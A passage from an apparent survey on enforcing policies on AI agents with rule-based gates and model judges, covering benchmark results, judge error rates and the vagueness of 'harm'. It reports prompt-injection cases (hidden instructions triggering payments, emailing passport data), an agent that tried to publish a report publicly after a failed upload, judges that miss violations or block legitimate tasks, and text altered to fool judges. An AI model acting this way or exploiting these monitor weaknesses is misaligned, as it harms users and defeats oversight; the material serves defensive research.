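Besides Agent-C, NOMOS and Soteria, two systems from 2026 use existing rule languages. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, whose rules are written in Datalog, a language for database queries. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret file, because a hidden instruction in the document could have prompted the email. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a language model writes policies in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access permissions.

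| System | Rule language | Who writes the rules | What is proved or checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Small language for order and data, translated into first-order logic | People; a language model in one test | Every call it lets through keeps the record compliant |
| FORGE | Datalog | People, or a language model whose output is then validated | A forbidden action never runs if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and its facts are right |
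| Cedar pipeline | Cedar | A language model, with a program and a second model as critics | The rules are well formed, do not contradict one another and are not empty |
| NOMOS | Fixed list of conditions attached to tools | A language model chooses from conditions that people prepared | Each rule can function; no proof about the whole set |
| Soteria | First-order logic | A language model drafts; people check and complete | A verified plan obeys the rules on every path; a monitor checks each call as well |

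Cedar keeps no memory between decisions, so a condition such as "after the booking was looked up" requires other software to supply the history. Agent-C handles order directly, including actions required later. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", the agent may open a file because it can still close it later. For each proposed call, a solver checks whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules.

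Soteria checks a plan before the agent calls any tool. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan for cancelling a booking looks up the booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old and then cancels. The policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The verifier finds that the plan can reach the cancellation without this check and returns it for repair. A gate would detect the omission only when the agent tried to cancel, and by then the agent might have taken other steps that it could not undo.

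### Violations and task success

Most tests of these systems use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. Many of the airline's tools carry out forbidden requests. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation usually fails the task.

Gates can therefore improve performance as well as compliance. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four simple checks by hand, such as whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. With an older, cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, the success rate on airline tasks rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Without the checks, 78 percent of failures were wrong database entries that produced no error message, so the agent had no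 sign of a mistake. When a check blocked the call, the agent could try again.

The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which at least one check blocked a call, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which may be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5 percent of the time, so even short handwritten rules need testing.

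The main results from these benchmarks are:

| Study and agent | Domain | Violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | airline | – | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-5.2 | airline | – | 61.2% → 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, average of three models | airline | – | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, average of three models | retail | – | 86.3% → 87.4% |
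| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 30.0% → 0% of tasks | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 7.0% → 0% of tasks | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, gemma-4-26B | airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, gemma-4-26B | retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |

The rows are not comparable with one another because the studies used different models and benchmark versions, and Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. The gpt-5.2 result is uncertain because it has not been repeated, and the changes in task success in the last two rows could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues found firmer evidence of improved reliability on the airline tasks, where the probability of solving a task in all three attempts rose from 23 to 37 percent.

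In the studies by Palumbo and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, gates improved task success less in retail than on the airline tasks. This is probably because the shop's tools already reject many forbidden requests with an error, which is the reason Reddy and colleagues give for their own retail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C was an exception and gained more in retail.

Soteria's results suggest that a plan helps an agent recover when a call is blocked. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, He and colleagues measured success rates 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. They also report no violations of the formal rules, as do Kamath and colleagues. Since both systems check every call against those rules, the lack of violations is evidence that enforcement works, but not that the rules match the written policy. Yu and colleagues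 instead measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. Of the 40 violations that remained in their retail tests, 21 involved two clauses that the automatic translation had missed.

### Errors in translating the policy

A gate applies a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Palumbo and colleagues state that translation by a language model carries no formal guarantee. The model may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text, or get a condition wrong.

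Yu and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a 26-billion-parameter model translate each policy five times. In the airline policy, 29 of the 79 candidate rules (37 percent) could not work as written, and in the retail policy 7 of 53 (13 percent) could not. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that look up a user's identity. The agent needed those two tools to authenticate anyone, so every conversation would have stalled.

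Software can find such defects without understanding the policy, just by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It removed the two lookup tools from the authentication rule's restriction and discarded rules that referred to information a tool never receives. These checks, a majority vote among the five translations, and the merging of duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate trial without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have refused every call in the airline domain.

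A rule can also run without errors but have the wrong meaning. A telephone company's instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues replay recorded conversations and count how many calls in successful runs each rule would have blocked. The overdue-bill rule would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests.

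Some errors passed every check. The airline's policy prohibits changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but permits an upgrade to a better cabin. The translated rule blocked both. Comparison with the handwritten rules did not reveal the mistake, because the people who wrote them had made it too. The researchers found it only by having another language model review the blocked calls against the full policy and then checking its objections. That reviewer was also unreliable. In an earlier audit, it disagreed with the handwritten rules on 77 calls, and the records showed that it was wrong on 30 of them.

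The written policy can itself be ambiguous. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. If the agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes" once, the text doesn't settle whether the airline meant this to confirm all three. When Yu and colleagues required a separate confirmation for each change, 66.3 percent of the changes made without a gate were violations. The figure fell to 36.8 percent when one "yes" could cover the whole list.

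The results for translation by stronger models are harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules for Agent-C, and a small agent completed 42.1 percent of tasks with these rules, the same as with handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but it is one test in one domain.

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar policies on recorded runs of an agent that works with medical records. Some runs came from a system that already enforced 23 handwritten rules. In that system, the agent tried to change a record in 86 ordinary runs, and the Cedar policies still blocked 85 of them. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to their policies' broader coverage. But a policy that blocked every change would score even higher, and they did not test whether the agent could still complete legitimate work. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to get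 confirmation and to restate the patient's identity before any change.

Human review is the most thorough remedy in use. For Soteria, people check the policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. They do this once per domain and reuse the result for every task. The review takes expert time, and the error about cabin upgrades shows that people can misread a clause too.

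### How much of a policy the rules can express

The only count of individual rules comes from the medical test. Hong and colleagues, whose work Mondl and colleagues extend, wrote a policy of 88 rules with the help of a language model and coded 23 of them (26 percent) by hand. The Cedar policies cover more, so this is a minimum, but Mondl and colleagues give no exact number. For the other two policies, the counts are by section. NOMOS found at least one candidate rule in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. All three policies consist largely of procedures, so the share of rules that software can check would probably be lower for a general code of conduct.

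Formal policies sometimes omit rules that software could check. Both τ²-bench policies allow only one tool call at a time, and software can easily count the calls. Palumbo and colleagues left this rule out of their Datalog policies, and with FORGE running, agents broke it in 34 percent of the airline turns in which they used tools.

Designers can sometimes replace a vague word in a rule with a condition that software can check. To keep a coding assistant from publishing insecure code, FORGE blocks the publish command until every recent edit has passed a security scanner. The rule then treats code as secure if it passed the scanner, so it won't block code with flaws the scanner doesn't detect.

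Such substitutes can also block legitimate actions. AgentDojo, a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the only place the account number appears. Yu and colleagues' rule allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, so the gate blocks this payment. On AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, their gate reduced successful attacks from 70.5 percent to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. On travel tasks, it fell by only 5 percentage points. Completion falls most where agents often have to act on names and addresses they find by reading. On AgentDojo as a whole, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

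Such rules mostly cannot enforce honesty. If a gate blocks a refund and the agent still tells the customer that the refund is on its way, the false statement involves no tool call for the gate to check. The gates for AgentDojo could not stop attacks whose only goal was to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its answer. Dignity is similarly hard to enforce, since an agent can process a return correctly while insulting the customer.

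Harm often involves a tool call, but the facts that make the call harmful may not be in the record. In one simulated banking run, hidden instructions led an agent to send four payments of $10,000, although the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues' gate allowed all four because the user had paid the recipients before. In a travel task, the agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that satisfied the rule because the user had mentioned it for another purpose. A stricter rule could tie each payment to a specific request, but software would then have to determine what the user had requested, which again requires interpreting ordinary language.

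## What happens to a rule when its concepts are judged with errors

Software can check one part of the policy "never send personal information to an unapproved recipient" exactly, by looking up the recipient on a list. The other part, whether the email contains personal information, requires judgment, because a sentence can identify a person without giving a name or number. A gate for this policy therefore needs a judge, usually a language model that scores the email, and a threshold for that score.

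### Two error rates and a base rate

A judge's miss rate is the share of true cases that it marks as false, and its false-alarm rate is the share of false cases that it marks as true. The number of errors of each kind also depends on how common violations are.

Suppose a company's agent writes 10,000 emails, of which 50 would break the rule. A gate with a 2 percent miss rate lets one of the 50 through. With a 3 percent false-alarm rate, it also blocks about 299 of the 9,950 harmless emails, so only 14 percent of its 348 blocks are correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because this gate judges 97 percent of the emails correctly, while a gate that allowed everything would judge 99.5 percent correctly.

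### How errors pass through "or", "and" and "unless"

Most policies combine several predicates. Suppose a rule uses two judged predicates, A and B, each with a 2 percent miss rate and a 3 percent false-alarm rate, and that the errors are independent:

| Rule | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if A | 2% | 3% |
| Block if A or B | 1.9% when only one is true | 5.9% |
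| Block if A and B | 4.0% | 2.9% when only one is true |
| Block if A, unless B | 4.9% | 2.9% when neither is true |

When a rule joins two predicates with "or", a false alarm on either one blocks a harmless action, so false alarms add up, whereas with "and" the gate has to detect both predicates, so misses add up. In a common-sense test described in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), a model asked what could have a hot handle wrongly accepted a plastic container and a glass jar. This did no harm when the answer options were joined by "or" but led to a wrong answer when they were joined by "and".

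When a rule has an exception, falsely detecting the exception can make the gate miss a violation. Suppose the rule blocks personal information unless the person concerned has agreed. The gate misses a violation if it overlooks the information (2 percent) or wrongly finds an agreement (3 percent). If these errors are independent, the miss rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.9 percent. More than half of that comes from false alarms, which in a rule without exceptions would only block text needlessly.

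Both effects appear in a widely used gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the gate that checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions, and the gate blocks an action only if both checks flag it. Adding the second check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 ordinary actions, but raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent.

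In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly applied the exception for user consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the gate treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

A 17 percent miss rate may still be better than the alternative, which is often to ask a person for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for permission. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and the gate stopped 89 percent. Testers stopped only six commands that the gate allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just 89.6 percent. Anthropic sells the product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so careful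 engineers would probably do better than 13.6 percent.

### What exact predicates allow

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out what a gate can guarantee with and without errors of judgement. The example is an assistant with three policies: the one about personal information, a daily limit on payments to each recipient, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. Software can check the last two exactly.

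With exact predicates, a gate can block every violation without ever interfering with an agent that is following the policy. Ray proves that this is possible for a policy exactly when two conditions hold. Every violation must become definite at some action, so that the gate can block that action, and the gate's memory must be able to track whatever the policy depends on. The payment limit meets both conditions, because the gate only has to store a running total for each recipient and day.

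The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. If the gate blocks a payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the money will already be gone. A gate that must decide at once therefore cannot enforce the policy, though a system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could.

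Rules can be hard to check for mistakes even when their predicates are exact. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A program can determine this for limits and quotas, because their counters only go up.

### The best trade between misses and false blocks

When a predicate is judged, the gate has to trade misses against false blocks. Suppose a judge rates each email's risk as high, medium or low, with these results:

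| Rating | Emails that violate the policy | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 3% |
| Medium | 18% | 12% |
| Low | 2% | 85% |

If the gate blocks only "high" emails, it misses 20 percent of violations and blocks 3 percent of harmless emails. If it also blocks "medium" emails, it misses 2 percent of violations and blocks 15 percent of harmless emails, or about 1,490 of the 9,950 in the example above. To miss exactly 5 percent of violations, it can block a random five-sixths of "medium" emails along with all "high" ones, which blocks 13 percent of harmless emails.

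These are the best results available from this judge. Neyman and Pearson showed in a theorem published in 1933 that the best rule first blocks the rating that is most common among violations relative to harmless cases, then the next, until the miss rate is low enough. Here "high" is about 27 times as common among violations as among harmless cases, and "medium" is 1.5 times as common. Ray applies the theorem to gates and concludes that no other rule can do better with the same information. Better results require a better judge or more information.

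The value of information is clearest when the same action can be allowed or forbidden. In one of Ray's tests, each of 123 tool calls appeared twice with identical wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give orders. A judge that sees only the call can't tell the versions apart. With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

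An actual judge can do worse with more information, even though the best possible rule never does. Anthropic's gate performed worse on the cases of overreach when its input also included the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic therefore gives it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, which also prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action.

### A certificate that blocking everything satisfies

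A developer can choose the threshold to guarantee a miss rate of at most δ on average. The method is related to the conformal prediction used in shields and requires n examples of real violations, each scored by the judge. The developer calculates (n + 1) × δ, rounds down to a whole number k, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. The gate blocks everything that scores at or above it. The guarantee holds if new violations resemble the examples.

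With 99 examples and a target of 5 percent, k is 100 × 0.05, or 5. With 17 examples, 18 × 0.05 is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No threshold then qualifies, so the gate must block everything. This satisfies the guarantee, which limits misses but not false blocks. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 examples. If the target covers a whole task of 20 steps and the developer divides it equally among them, each step's target is 0.25 percent, which requires at least 399 examples. Developers can avoid the division by calibrating on whole recorded tasks, if they have enough of them.

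A certificate therefore provides little information about a gate unless one also knows what the gate blocks. Ray calibrated four judges from the same model family to a 10 percent target on a set of 60 tool calls. All four stayed below the target on average. The smallest did so by blocking every harmless call, the next blocked 58 percent of them, and the two largest blocked 3 and 4 percent.

Ray's largest comparison used 23 judges and 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. The judges' AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing. At a 5 percent target, all 23 blocked everything, because Ray set aside half of the 35 attacks for testing, which left too few for calibration. At a 10 percent target, Ray's reference judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 percent of attacks and blocked 78 percent of harmless requests. Larger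 models did not consistently do better. The judges saw only the bare instructions, some of which don't indicate where they came from, so the same models could probably do better with context.

Two other papers adapt the method. Some judges answer only "block" or "allow", which leaves no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead searches for a wording of the judge's instructions that has a certified miss rate and lets as many harmless requests through as possible. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits for different parts of a tool call, such as the recipient and the amount of a payment, because a low average miss rate could hide a high one for the part that matters most.

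All these guarantees assume that nobody is trying to fool the judge. Ray finds that deliberately changing the text a judge reads can greatly increase its misses.

### Why a running gate can behave differently from its test

Developers usually test a judge on recorded actions, but a gate that blocks an action also changes what the agent does next. Anthropic describes an agent that proposed a worse action after meeting an obstacle. When its upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the gate stopped it.

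Ray proves that no amount of recorded data can determine how well a gate will work once this happens. For example, two agents, A and B, could behave identically without a gate, while a judge gives every action the same score. Each agent's first action is a violation with probability 0.1. If the gate allows that action, the agent's next action is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, A's next action is still always harmless, but B's is a violation with probability 0.1.

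To rule out all violations, the gate has to block the first action in both cases, because the scores don't help it. With the first agent, it can then stop blocking, so it blocks 0.9 harmless actions on average. With the second agent, it has to block again, which doubles the average to 1.8. Recordings made without the gate are identical for the two agents, so the developers have to run the agent with the gate to find out which average applies.

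Ray did this with a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks that contained planted instructions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 to 30 could be chance. The drop to 4 is real, but it happened because the gate blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this judge blocked 85 percent of calls and reduced completed tasks from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

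A second run compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 only when it was on. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate on as proof that blocking can steer an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these attacks may reflect variation between runs, since the number of successful attacks on these tasks without a gate also changed, from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second.

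### Judges that can only narrow what exact rules permit

Restricting what a judgement can decide can limit the damage when it is wrong. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a gate from Google that does this. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a policy for that one task. If the request is "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", exact rules permit the agent to read that file and then send one email to Alice's address. A language model also judges whether the email is a faithful summary. The gate allows the email only if the exact rules permit it and the judge approves, so the worst a wrong judgement can cause is a bad email to Alice.

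The rule about personal information lacks this protection. It allows an email to any address as long as the judge finds no personal information in it, so a single miss can send a customer's file to a stranger. A designer could add an exact limit, such as allowing only addresses that the user named. Exceptions have the same weakness, because a judge that wrongly finds consent allows something that would otherwise be blocked. Anthropic has since removed the consent exception for sending code or secrets to outsiders. Its gate is now designed never to approve this, and a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

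To measure how much the exact rules achieve alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the agent and that every judge wrongly answers "yes". They then checked whether the policy still permitted any series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task, using AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The ranges cover four models:

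| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 23–35% | 63–85% |

More than 80 percent of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, such as false statements in a document the agent was supposed to write. Exact rules can't stop these, so they are the cases where the judge matters. The test assumed that every judge fails, so it doesn't measure how many a working judge would catch.

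A judge that can only narrow the rules can still block legitimate work. In one task, the user asked to change a rent "standing order", and the judge refused because the bank's records listed the rent as a one-time payment. On AgentDojo, Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than an agent with no gate. It blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and the agent went on to make a permitted call in only 17 cases.

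*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing between answers to a question. Compared with a majority vote, the same judge's scores lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points or raised it by 6.7, depending on when the judge was allowed to overrule the default answer. In this small test, those differences amount to two or three answers out of 30.

### Whether splitting a policy reduces its errors

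Designers can also split a complicated policy into narrow questions, but this helps only if the narrow questions are much easier to answer than the whole. If a violation requires k conditions and the judge misses each with probability p, independently of the others, it misses the violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With five conditions and a 2 percent miss rate for each, the judge misses 9.6 percent of violations. To do as well as a single question with a 5 percent miss rate, each of the five would need a miss rate of about 1 percent.

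*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), written by two employees of the company Plurai, describes a system that turns a policy into a short program. In the program, a cheap language model answers narrow questions, exact functions handle things like word counts, and ordinary code combines the results. The search for a program starts with the whole policy as one question. A stronger model then looks for errors, rewrites or splits the questions, and writes new test cases that the program is likely to fail.

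They tested it on four tasks. These were checking an automated critic of fitness advice, deciding whether a support agent called in a human at the right time, checking a plan buried in a long log, and finding the parts of a screen that a user's message refers to. The table compares SCOPE with the better of two methods that improve the wording of a single question. The scores are accuracy, except that the last row measures how far the chosen parts overlap with the correct ones:

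| Task | Weak model, one question | Weak model, SCOPE | Strong model, one question | Strong model, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 69% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Support | 61% | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| Plan | 66% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| Screen | 56% | 78% | 89% | 89% |

The weak model, gpt-5.4-nano, gained 16 to 22 points, and the stronger one, gemini-3.5-flash, gained at most 9. On the critic task, one search with the stronger model ended with a single question, so all of that search's improvement came from better wording.

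Splitting alone doesn't explain the gains. Mazza and Levi also tested CheckEval, an existing method that splits a policy into a checklist and scores each case by its share of "yes" answers. On the plan task, the weak model got 54 percent right with the checklist and 59 percent when asked directly. SCOPE's code can express exceptions and counts, which a share of "yes" answers can't. For example, the code can count how often a customer has repeated a request and compare the number with the policy's limit of three.

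The results give accuracy on test sets with many violations, but not the separate miss and false-alarm rates that someone installing a gate most needs to know. If a judge with 95 percent accuracy has a 5 percent error rate of each kind, it would miss two or three of the 50 bad emails in the earlier example and block about 500 good ones. The test sets were also small, with 71 to 286 cases. The case for splitting may rest more on cost and consistency than on accuracy. When each model repeated the screen task five times, two cheaper models running SCOPE's programs changed their answers on 5 to 7 percent of cases, while two large reasoning models given the whole policy changed theirs on 26 and 37 percent.

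Studies of fact-checking, where a judge compares a text with evidence, find that splitting the text into parts and judging each one can make the results more or less accurate. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four judges were 7 to 16 points more accurate on one dataset when they assessed an answer as a whole. Most of the gap came from answers that the evidence only partly supported. On another dataset, splitting was at least as accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Splitting a claim improved results when each part came with its own evidence, but made them worse on one dataset when the parts were noisy and lacked their own evidence.

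Splitting a judgement into steps can also change which answers a judge tends to give without making it better at judging. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that declare a claim true or false when the evidence conflicts. Making one judge list the evidence on each side first removed 17 of these errors, but the judge also wrongly reported a conflict in 11 new cases. Information can also get lost between steps, even when every step is correct. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures accuracy losses of up to 40 points from this and finds that repeating the original problem in a later step helps.

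The arithmetic for split policies assumed independent errors, which is usually wrong for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that more accurate models agreed more. Correlated errors can be an advantage for a split policy. Suppose ten judges look for different kinds of violation, each with a 3 percent false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, together they block 26 percent of harmless actions. Ray's bounds for any pattern of errors run from 3 percent, when all the false alarms fall on the same actions, to 30 percent, when they never coincide.

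Shared errors are a drawback when several judges check the same thing as backups for one another. If three judges are each wrong 15 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6 percent of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that this rises to about 11 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the value it assumes for models from the same family. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 15 percent of the time, so the second and third judges add expense without improving accuracy.

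## Whether words such as harm can be given exact definitions

To measure a judge's error rate, developers need a right answer for every case. There is always one for "this email goes to an address that is not on the list", but there may not be one for "this email would harm someone", so a gate against harmful emails can fail even with perfect detectors. Suppose a company defines a harmful email as one that contains a threat or a home address, and its detectors for both never make a mistake. The gate blocks a birthday party invitation because it gives the host's address, and it lets through a betting offer to someone who is trying to give up gambling. Both errors happen because the definition doesn't match what the company wanted to prevent.

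### Unforeseen cases and blurred boundaries

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have an "open texture". However carefully people define such a word, an unforeseen case can turn up that the definition doesn't settle. He imagined an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't determine whether such an animal would be a cat.

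H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but perhaps not roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought judges have to choose whether the rule applies in such cases. His critic Lon Fuller answered that even the clear cases depend on what the rule is for. If a group wanted to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, the truck would be a vehicle by any definition, but the people who wrote the rule probably didn't mean to keep it out.

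An engineer automating the gate of a park that bans vehicles might define a vehicle as anything with a motor and wheels. Even if the gate detected motors and wheels perfectly, it would turn away a motorised wheelchair and admit a horse-drawn cart. The engineer can add exceptions, but only for cases they think of.

Vagueness is a different problem, because it arises even in familiar cases where everyone knows all the facts. The standard illustration is the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. If that is always true, then removing one grain at a time will eventually leave a single grain that is still a heap. "Harm", "danger" and "privacy" have blurred boundaries of this kind.

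### Three ways to treat a blurred line

Take the rule "never pass a cyclist dangerously close". French traffic law requires a gap of at least 1 metre in towns and 1.5 metres elsewhere, so suppose that any cutoff between 1 and 1.5 metres is an acceptable reading of "dangerously close". There are three common ways to make the rule exact.

A designer can define "dangerously close" with one sharp line, such as 1.25 metres. The designer can also give the phrase a degree of truth that falls evenly from 1 at 1 metre to 0 at 1.5 metres. Fuzzy logic, which some researchers use to train networks, works with such degrees. The third option, which philosophers call supervaluationism, counts a statement as true only if it is true for every acceptable choice of line.

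| Gap | Sharp line at 1.25 m | Degree of "dangerously close" | On every acceptable line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | dangerous | 1 | dangerous |
| 1.2 m | dangerous | 0.6 | undecided |
| 1.3 m | not dangerous | 0.4 | undecided |
| 1.6 m | not dangerous | 0 | not dangerous |

The treatments also answer the paradox differently. Its argument here would be that if a gap is dangerously close, a gap one centimetre wider is too, so after 50 steps a gap of 1.5 metres is dangerously close. With a sharp line, one of the 50 steps is false. With degrees, each step is true to degree 0.98, and the small losses add up until the degree of truth reaches 0 after 50 steps. With supervaluation, one step fails wherever the line is drawn, so it is true that some step fails, but no single step fails on every line.

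But a car must either pass or hold back at 1.3 metres. With the sharp line, it may pass. A degree of 0.4 doesn't decide the matter until someone sets a limit, and a limit of 0.5 puts the line at 1.25 metres again. If the car passes only when the gap is safe on every acceptable line, it needs 1.5 metres. If it holds back only when the gap is dangerous on every line, it needs 1 metre. The same sentence therefore produces three different limits, and there is no logical reason to prefer any of them.

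Degrees of truth are useful for comparing options, such as passing the cyclist slightly close and waiting behind for a long time, but they can make a contradiction partly true. At 1.3 metres, a common fuzzy logic gives "this is dangerously close and it is not" a degree of 0.4. Supervaluation correctly makes that statement false, but it depends on a range of acceptable cutoffs. That range has no exact limits either, since nothing makes 1.5 metres an acceptable cutoff and 1.51 an unacceptable one.

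### How much people disagree

In a 2017 study, Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon had about ten people judge whether each comment in a large set from Wikipedia was a personal attack. Their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Personal attack" is narrower than "harm", so agreement about harm may be lower. Disagreement can also come from careless reading or different standards, so a low score doesn't prove that a word has no exact meaning.

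Disagreement about what counts as harm limits how closely any formula can match people's judgments. Suppose everyone agrees that 40 percent of cases are harmful and another 40 percent are harmless, but people split evenly on each remaining case. A formula that gives one verdict per case will contradict half of the people on every disputed case. So even if it matches everyone on the other 80 percent, it will disagree with a randomly chosen person at least 10 percent of the time.

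Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a stronger claim, that every specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm is incomplete. If O is the truth about harm and S is the specification, the claim is

I(O; S) < H(O)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about O, measured in bits, and I(O; S) is how much of it the specification removes. In the example above, H(O) is 1 bit for a random person's answer, and the best possible formula removes 0.8 of it. But Young relies on the data processing inequality, which only shows that the left side can't be larger than the right. If a specification matched the truth in every case, the two sides would be equal. The strict inequality therefore requires assuming that no specification matches perfectly, which is the point in dispute. Young suggests estimating H(O) from annotators' disagreement about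 medical and driving dilemmas, but has not yet reported any measurements.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley found such serious counterexamples to this definition that he called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Two groups of researchers have since tried to rescue the notion with mathematics.

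Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. If the action a leads to the outcome y, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person, then in a simplified form the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(the default would have led to y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive, so a system that only counts survivors rates the treatments equally, although doctors prefer treatment 1. The definition of harm explains this preference. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so it does no harm. Half of the patients that treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10 percent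 of all patients.

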